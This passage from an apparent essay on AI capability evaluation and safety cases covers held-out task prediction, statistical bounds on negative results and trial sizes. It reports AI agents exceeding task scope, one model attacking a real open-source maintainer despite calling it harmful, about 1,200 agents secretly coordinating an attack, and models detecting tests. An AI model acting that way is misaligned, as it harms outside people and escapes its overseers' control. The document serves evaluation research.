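The agent in this incident also looked for a substitute. The intended solution was inside the simulated network, and AISI reports that the agent kept searching for a way through when the task proved difficult. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks probably push models towards more transgressive methods, but this can't fully explain the behaviour, since the agent sometimes went outside the scope even when it had what it needed to solve the task properly. An evaluator who saw only that the agent was stuck in the network might have concluded that it had run out of options.

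The plan failed because the maintainer refused, but one refusal is very weak evidence that persuasive skill is a bottleneck. A system that could persuade half of all maintainers would still fail with the first one half the time.

The plan needed technical skill, so a model that couldn't write working malicious code would not have got as far as the maintainer. To that extent, the case is compatible with confinement. But Mythos 5 was already strong at the skill the cyber tests measured, and once a model is past that bottleneck, it is limited by something those tests didn't measure.

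### Whether a cyber score would have predicted the incident

AISI would have learned from a high cyber score that Mythos 5 could do the technical part. That alone might have justified tighter controls, and AISI acknowledges that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't review that decision quickly enough as models' skills advanced. But AISI could not have learned from the score how well the model would deceive people, or whether it would try when nobody had asked it to.

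Replays of the incident suggest that this second gap was large. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted the task from one point in the original run. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Cyber skill could explain this only if it differed enormously between these models, and the best models have recently scored fairly close together on AISI's ranges.

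In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the same run in more detail, starting just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. In long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

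After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. When allowed to continue, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

This limits what evaluators can learn from testing one area at a time. Suppose they had run a cyber test on Mythos 5 and, separately, asked it whether attacking outsiders was acceptable. They could have found that the model was skilled and answered correctly about what was in scope, but neither result would have shown what happened when it had to apply that judgement during a hard cyber task.

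Other models showed the same mismatch, though usually less strongly. Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested often continued the attack in conditions where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed clear evidence of a mismatch. The other models look worse in these results than in Anthropic's replays, perhaps because AISI resumed the run when the attack was already prepared, and a model may be more likely to continue an attack than to begin one.

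The exception was Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, which produced no attacks. The researchers' manual review suggests that part of the improvement may come from the model more often recognising that it might be in a test. If so, it could behave differently in real use. The researchers excluded GPT-6 Astra from this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

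The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* quotes Anthropic's view that the underlying failures are "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents". That seems right, since ignoring evidence of harm to other people doesn't require a computer network. It is therefore odd to rely on a cyber test to find such failures. AISI found this one only because its agents had open access to the internet.

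AISI asks for caution because it saw only a few events, under unusual conditions, and can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Still, a low cyber score would have been more informative here than a high one, because it would have indicated that this attack was unlikely. A high score is compatible with both Mythos 5's conduct and that of the five models that stayed within the scope.

### Coordination between agents

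One of the agents in AISI's evaluation left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. A much larger case occurred the same month in the OpenAI evaluation that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a shared place to leave messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

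Besides sharing tips, the agents organized their work. One acted as coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted often passed parts of the work on to others. METR examined 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents also developed simple rules about who owned a task and when others should stop.

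Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk but produced information for the others. According to METR, this was often how the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. A test of a single agent would miss such behaviour, because a lone agent has no others to delegate to and gains nothing from an experiment that ruins its own result.

Even if agents don't divide the work, sharing results can remove a bottleneck. In another invented example, each agent has a 0.1% chance of finding the solution to a difficult step. Evaluators who ran a single agent 100 times would see no successes about 90% of the time. Among 1,200 independent agents, there is about a 70% chance that at least one finds the solution, and if it can share that solution, all of them can get past the step. The real gain would probably be smaller, since copies of one model tend to fail at the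 same steps.

METR's figures are approximate because its investigators handed much of the analysis of over a thousand very long transcripts to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and a small part of the communication was missing from their data. Even so, the number of agents involved and the milestones they reached together are hard to explain as 1,200 separate efforts. The incident doesn't show how well the same models would coordinate on a task that they couldn't break into small technical experiments, such as gaining influence over an institution.

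## How to test when the assumptions are uncertain

Evaluators can't test every task, every mixture of skills or every way that a thousand agents might share the work. But they can check the correlation assumption on the model they are testing, quantify how much evidence its failures provide, and look for harmful strategies outside the usual domains. Most available remedies help with the correlation assumption. The confinement assumption is harder to test because there is no list of strategies from which to draw a random sample.

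### Predicting tasks before running them

Evaluators can check the correlation assumption by making predictions from it:

1. They write a list of tasks that covers the whole domain. In cyber, they could start from Irregular's five skills and include each one in several settings, such as office networks and industrial control systems.
2. They choose some tasks at random from every part of the list and set them aside.
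3. They test the model on the other tasks.
4. They write down a predicted score for each held-out task, with a margin of error, and only then run it.

The forecast needs to come before the results, because anyone who has seen the results can find a formula that fits them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) suggests such forecasts as evidence that test tasks represent real ones.

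Counting errors in each direction separately is useful because the dangerous errors are scores far above their predictions. Because the predictions are about the model being evaluated, they could also reveal a model like the retrained one in the earlier login example.

Some held-out tasks should be long. *PACE* (2026) argues that results on expensive agentic benchmarks should in principle be predictable from cheaper tests, because repairing real software takes planning, writing code and checking it, and cheaper tests measure all three. But GLM-5.2 got less far on the simulated network than its results on AISI's short cyber tasks predicted, so evaluators should check such predictions in each domain.

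*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a standard for how well proxy tasks should predict results on similar tasks, which is that they should explain more than 25% of the variance. That is lenient for a safety decision, because at that threshold the correlation is 0.50 and the typical prediction error is only 13% smaller than with no test.

Even very accurate predictions support the correlation assumption only for the tasks on the list. If nobody listed tricking staff by telephone, the held-out tasks won't include it either. The check also provides no evidence for or against the confinement assumption.

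### Putting a limit on a negative result

Suppose the model fails every attempt. If its true success rate is p, the chance of n independent failures in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. After 60 failures, this chance drops below 5% for any p above 4.9%, so evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 5%. Lower limits need many more attempts:

| Success rate to rule out with 95% confidence | Failures needed, with no success |
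|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The limit applies only to tasks like those the evaluators sampled. Sixty attempts at one task give an upper limit on the success rate for that task, whereas one attempt at each of 60 tasks, drawn at random from a list of 500, gives a limit only on the average over the list. A model that always succeeds at 20 of the 500 could still produce the same result, and an attacker would use those 20 tasks.

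Ten attempts at each of six tasks may provide much less information than 60 independent attempts. If a model that fails a task once will always fail it, there are only six independent results, and the upper limit rises to 39%.

A limit of 5% may also be too high to be reassuring. If the true rate were just under 5%, an attacker who tried another 60 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

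*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) turns this reasoning into a formal test. Evaluators assume that the success rate is at least as high as a safety threshold, and conclude that it is lower only if they see so few successes that the result would be unlikely at the threshold. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the skill is absent. When the researchers applied the test to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered, meaning that the evaluators had run too few attempts to support the accompanying policy claims.

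The paper also gives a sequential version, which needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the skill is absent. After each attempt, evaluators calculate how much better the results so far fit a low success rate than the threshold rate, and they stop once the evidence is strong enough either way. In the author's own example, evaluators want to distinguish a success rate of 0.5% from one of 5%, with at most a 5% chance of mistaking either for the other. A fixed plan needs 124 attempts. The sequential plan stops after 64 if they all fail, and averages about 80 when the true rate is 0.5%.

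Testing many skills also raises the chance of wrongly declaring one absent. If a model had each of 20 skills at exactly the threshold, separate tests at the 5% level would make this mistake at least once 64% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi correct for this. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% level by the number of skills. When the threshold is a 5% success rate, this raises the number of failures needed per skill from 59 to 117. A developer who claims only that the model lacks *all* 20 skills doesn't need the correction. That claim can be wrong only if the model has a skill that its test declares absent, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

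These methods don't relieve either assumption, because they cover only the sampled tasks.

### Describing tasks by the abilities they demand

Two tasks that both count as "cyber" can require quite different abilities. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate each task by the abilities it demands instead of by its domain. They call the rated collection of tasks ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels", and *Nature* published the work in 2026. There are 18 scales:

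| Group | Number of scales | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | 11 | Attention, logical reasoning, modelling other minds, knowing the limits of one's knowledge |
| Knowledge | 5 | Natural sciences, social sciences, everyday knowledge |
| Other sources of difficulty | 2 | How unusual the task is, how long it takes a competent person |

Each scale runs from 0, for a task that doesn't need the ability, to 5 or more. Every level has a written description and three example questions. GPT-4o used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and added a separate number for how hard each answer is to guess. On a sample of questions, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings five people agreed on.

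To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers took the questions that demanded no more on any other scale and plotted the model's success rate against the demand level. The model's ability is the level at which the fitted curve reaches 50%. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of those questions correctly. If the test had repeated its hardest questions 500 times, that percentage would have fallen below 40%, but the ability would have stayed at 4.3. The ability also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, unlike a factor score.

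Comparing a model's abilities with a task's demands gives a prediction of whether the model will succeed. In the paper's example, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the second demand is well above its ability on that scale. For more precise predictions, the researchers trained a separate statistical predictor for each of 15 models. Each predictor takes a question's 19 ratings and returns the model's probability of success.

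They measured accuracy by the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, where guessing would score 0.50. They compared it with a language model that they had trained to predict success from the text of the question:

| Questions to predict | Predictor using demand ratings | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
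| Tasks left out of the training | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of the training | 0.75 | 0.69 |

Microsoft's *ADeLe* gives an accuracy of about 88% for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. This seems to be their score on familiar tasks (0.88 and 0.87), not the share of predictions that came true.

Evaluators would mostly depend on the last row, because a harmful strategy is usually unlike anything in the test set. A score of 0.75 means the predictor puts one in four such pairs of questions in the wrong order. The score for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, was 0.71. Zhou and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from a shortage of questions in the collection that are hard enough for the best models. The predicted probabilities were more reliable on average, with a typical calibration error of about 4 percentage points, so the method is better at estimating how many of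 a hundred new tasks a model can do than at predicting which ones.

The method partly reduces the need for the correlation assumption, because it bases predictions on what a task demands and trains each predictor on one model's own results. It also helps somewhat with the confinement assumption. For example, no company has a test for the strategy described earlier, in which an adviser talks managers into weaker safety testing, but evaluators could break that strategy into steps, rate what each step demands, and compare the ratings with the model's abilities.

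Persuasion would depend heavily on modelling other minds, and the collection has only about 300 questions to measure that ability. The scales are also broad. Physics and biology share the natural-science scale, so a model with extra training in virology could have an ordinary natural-science score despite a dangerous skill in virology, which would be a problem for a biosecurity evaluator.

Version 1.0 also covers agents poorly, because it is limited to text and contains few tasks that require interaction. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) points out that such profiles describe only the underlying model, while memory, planning software and tools can make up for its weaknesses. Evaluators also can't rate the demands of a strategy that nobody has thought of.

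### A general index as a warning signal

Evaluators can use a general capability index such as Epoch's to decide when to test more widely, though it can't show that a model is safe. If a new model scores above a set level, the developer also tests domains it normally leaves out. This trigger will produce false alarms and miss some dangerous models.

The calculation below is the author's own. It assumes that the index correlates at 0.75 with a dangerous skill and that danger begins 2 spreads above the average model.

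| Index level that triggers wider testing (spreads above average) | Share of models that trigger it | Share of triggers that are false alarms | Share of dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 93% | 3% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 88% | 13% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 78% | 35% |

Missing a dangerous skill is worse than raising a false alarm, so a low trigger makes sense. A developer whose new models are always among the best would set off any sensible trigger every time, so the index is more useful to governments and people who publish models, who have to choose which of many smaller models to examine closely.

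The miss rates are also underestimates for models with specialised training, because such training may barely change the index. Evaluators therefore need other triggers for testing, such as new training data in a dangerous domain, new tools or permissions, or a plan to run a very large number of copies together.

ADeLe Team, which includes the method's developers, also objects that the scale of Epoch's index depends on the models and benchmarks used to build it, which change every few months. The capability level that a fixed trigger value represents could therefore drift, and evaluators would have to recalculate the trigger whenever the scale changes.

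Vaccaro and colleagues propose a more direct forecast. They would use results from earlier trials with people to predict, from a new model's benchmark scores, how much it helps people do harm. If the forecast passed a set level, they would run a new trial. This method needs results from many trials, and too few have been run so far. A change in how people use models could also make the forecasts wrong, just as AI agents made the chatbot results that RAND described out of date.

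A warning signal makes evaluators slightly less dependent on the confinement assumption because it leads them to look beyond the usual domains, but they still won't know where to look.

### Safety margins

A developer can also act before a model reaches the dangerous level. The factor model in the section on correlation gives a rough idea of how large a safety margin to leave. With an error of 0.50 spreads, a margin of 0.82 spreads leaves a 5% chance that a given untested skill is above the dangerous level. With a hundred untested skills and independent errors, the margin has to be 1.64 spreads to keep the chance that any of them is above that level at 5%. Thorough testing inside the domain cuts the error to 0.32 spreads and the margin for a hundred skills to 1.05.

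To measure a margin, evaluators need tasks that range from easy to very hard. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* suggests running each task several times, plotting the success rate against difficulty, and finding the difficulty at which success falls to a set rate, such as 10%. The margin is the distance between that difficulty and the difficulty of the dangerous task. If several combinations of skills would be enough, evaluators should measure the distance to the nearest one.

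The margin also has to allow for improvements after release, such as the one Project Naptime's scaffold brought to GPT-4 Turbo. Goemans and colleagues recommend cautious thresholds because attackers may have better tools or training data than the evaluators.

Margins make errors in the correlation assumption less harmful, but they don't do the same for the confinement assumption, because evaluators can't measure how close a model is to having a dangerous combination of skills that they haven't identified.

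### Expert probing and trials with people

The most useful way to test confinement is probably to ask experts to cause a particular harm in simulation, by any route they like. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that red-teaming usually stops once a model produces harmful text, so nobody learns whether a user could have acted on it. Evaluators should continue until the expert has a complete plan, then list the skills each step needs. They should also recruit experts from outside the tested domains, such as fraud investigators or people who have run political campaigns.

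One workable plan that needs no tested skill would refute confinement. Finding none is much weaker evidence for it, because the experts have limited time and may all overlook the same thing.

Trials with people test something closer to the harm itself. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three groups: people working without AI, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The main result is the ratio

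U = performance with the AI / performance without it

A U of 5 means people do five times as well with the model as without it. Comparing them with the AI-only group shows whether they contributed anything or merely passed on the model's answers.

The researchers want a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and give a U of 5, a fivefold improvement, as an example. If 5% of people succeed without AI, detecting that effect takes about 77 people in each of the two human groups, by the author's own calculation. Detecting a doubling would take about 715 per group. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was large enough to show that a fivefold improvement was unlikely, but not to show the same for a doubling.

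When a trial finds no significant difference, Vaccaro and colleagues ask for an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect is small enough to fall within limits the evaluators set in advance. They also want lenient corrections for testing many outcomes, whereas Bukkapatnam and Karuturi want strict ones. Both recommendations are cautious because the corrections apply to opposite claims. A strict correction would make it harder for Vaccaro and colleagues to detect harm, but it makes it harder for Bukkapatnam and Karuturi to declare a skill absent.

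Trials reduce the need for the correlation assumption, because evaluators no longer have to infer from a test score how much a model helps. But they don't show what the model could do on its own or for people with different skills.

### Stating both assumptions in the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The UK's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) stresses that engineers in such industries keep the safety case up to date from the start of development until the system is retired.

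Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for an inability argument in cyber. It has three stages:

1. **Risk models.** Each combines an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. Developers examine at least the "easiest" ones, which need the least skill.
2. **Proxy tasks.** The template uses two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. The pass marks come from how well attackers of different skill levels do. The claim fails if the model raises a non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" or above.
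3. **Evaluation.** Developers report the results, along with evidence that they brought out the model's full ability and that it did not underperform on purpose.

The template also lists "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false. One is that evaluators may have a commercial incentive to choose tasks the model does badly on.

In the template by Goemans and colleagues, the confinement assumption is the claim that developers have identified all the major risk domains. They treat this claim as outside the template's scope and expect developers to support it with third-party assessments. Even within cyber, they concede that evaluators may not be able to foresee new kinds of attack, so the template's inability argument covers only conventional attacks. For new kinds, the template relies on monitoring after release and on being able to take the model offline, which is impossible once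 the weights are public.

The claim that proxy tasks strongly predict success in real attacks relies on the correlation assumption. Developers can support this claim with experiments or expert opinion. Focusing on the easiest risk models also assumes that a model unable to enable the easiest attacks is unlikely to be a concern elsewhere. This would be safe if the same attacks were easy for models and people. But Kimi K3 took over AISI's simulated corporate network once, although it had never achieved a full browser exploit, so the tests evaluators consider easy may not be the easiest for the model.

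The template includes several other claims of completeness as assumptions without evidence, such as the claim that evaluators have considered every cause of poor elicitation. Goemans and colleagues also treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest adding probabilities in later versions. That could make a large difference. If an argument needs five independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 77%.

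*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar inability argument and does not claim it would be sufficient, even for systems of the near future. But writing the assumptions down gives outsiders something specific to dispute. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists "Threat modeling is sufficient" as a numbered claim in its argument about misaligned models and includes a section defending it. Other developers could likewise state and defend the confinement assumption in their arguments about misuse.

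### Where inability arguments still carry weight

In cyber, an inability argument no longer works for most of the best models. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical cyber level in September 2026, so the company now needs another argument, such as one about safeguards. Anthropic claims only that it sees no indication that Opus 5.5 can develop new offensive capabilities, but it still restricts what the model will do in cyber.

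Biology is more mixed. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can in effect replace the rare experts needed to make a new weapon. In early September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but, "with some uncertainty", not CB-2. Later that month, it came to the same conclusion about Opus 5.5, which it said differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2.

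Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2*, 2026) and again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the evidence from the system card. Participants spent up to 16 hours working with the model on a task about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in that time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new or important an idea was.

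This is a bottleneck argument where the missing skill is expert judgement. It is fairly convincing for attackers who have no expert. An attacker who already has one could rely on that person to judge the ideas and on the model for everything else.

thezvi agrees with the decision on CB-2, but objects that Anthropic doesn't say what result would have crossed the threshold. Without a number, outsiders can't tell how large the safety margin is or how quickly it is shrinking. There is also a new reason to doubt poor results. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, although suspicion alone doesn't show that it held back.

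The claim that current models lack dangerous ability in AI research is disputed. Anthropic considers Opus 5.5 far from able to replace its researchers and does not see AI causing a sustained doubling of its pace of development. thezvi rejects a similar conclusion about Mythos 5.2, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. That estimate was for a different internal model, which thezvi considers reasonably close in ability.

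Inability arguments remain strongest for models well behind the leading ones. For those models, they matter most when the developer plans to publish the weights, because users can then remove any safeguards.

### An evaluation plan for one domain

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a mid-sized model and claims that the model can't take over a small company's network. The numbers in this plan are illustrative.

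1. **State the claim.** With the best agent software available, the model takes over fewer than 1% of the small corporate networks it attacks. The developer writes down both assumptions and the evidence for each.
2. **List the tasks.** Evaluators write ten tasks for each of Irregular's five skills in each of four settings, which makes 200. They set aside three from each group of ten, 60 in all.
3. **Bring out the model's ability.** They train away refusals, train the model on worked demonstrations and give it good tools. Then they run the other 140 tasks.
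4. **Predict the held-out tasks.** For each one, they write down a score that the model should exceed only one time in 20, and then run it. About three of the 60 scores should be too high by chance. Seven or more would happen only 3% of the time if the predictions were sound and the errors independent, so the evaluators would reject the correlation assumption and test far more of the domain.
5. **Run whole attacks.** People who did not write the tasks build 299 varied networks, with defenders and with simulated staff whom the model can try to trick. The model attacks each network once, and a single success ends the claim. This rule is strict, since a model with a true success rate of 0.1% would still fail it about a quarter of the time.
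6. **Check the margin.** Evaluators repeat the attacks on easier networks, or start the model halfway through. If it then often succeeds, it is too close to the line.
7. **Look for other routes.** Experts in fraud, persuasion and company operations try to disable a simulated company by any means, with the model's help. If they find a plan that needs no cyber skill, the developer can't use the cyber results to claim that the model is unable to disable a company.
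8. **Run a trial with people.** About 77 non-experts attack a test network with the model, and another 77 use only tools that are already public. This would probably detect a fivefold improvement, but could easily miss a doubling.

The general index and the ability profile help evaluators plan tests. A high index would justify more held-out tasks, and high ability at modelling other minds would justify testing on more networks where the model can deceive staff.

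If the model passes every step, the developer can report with 95% confidence that the model, using the agent software available during testing, takes over fewer than 1% of networks like the 299 tested. Better software may come out a month later. The developer can then revise the safety case but can't recall the weights, so the margin in step 6 has to be large enough before release to cover such improvements.
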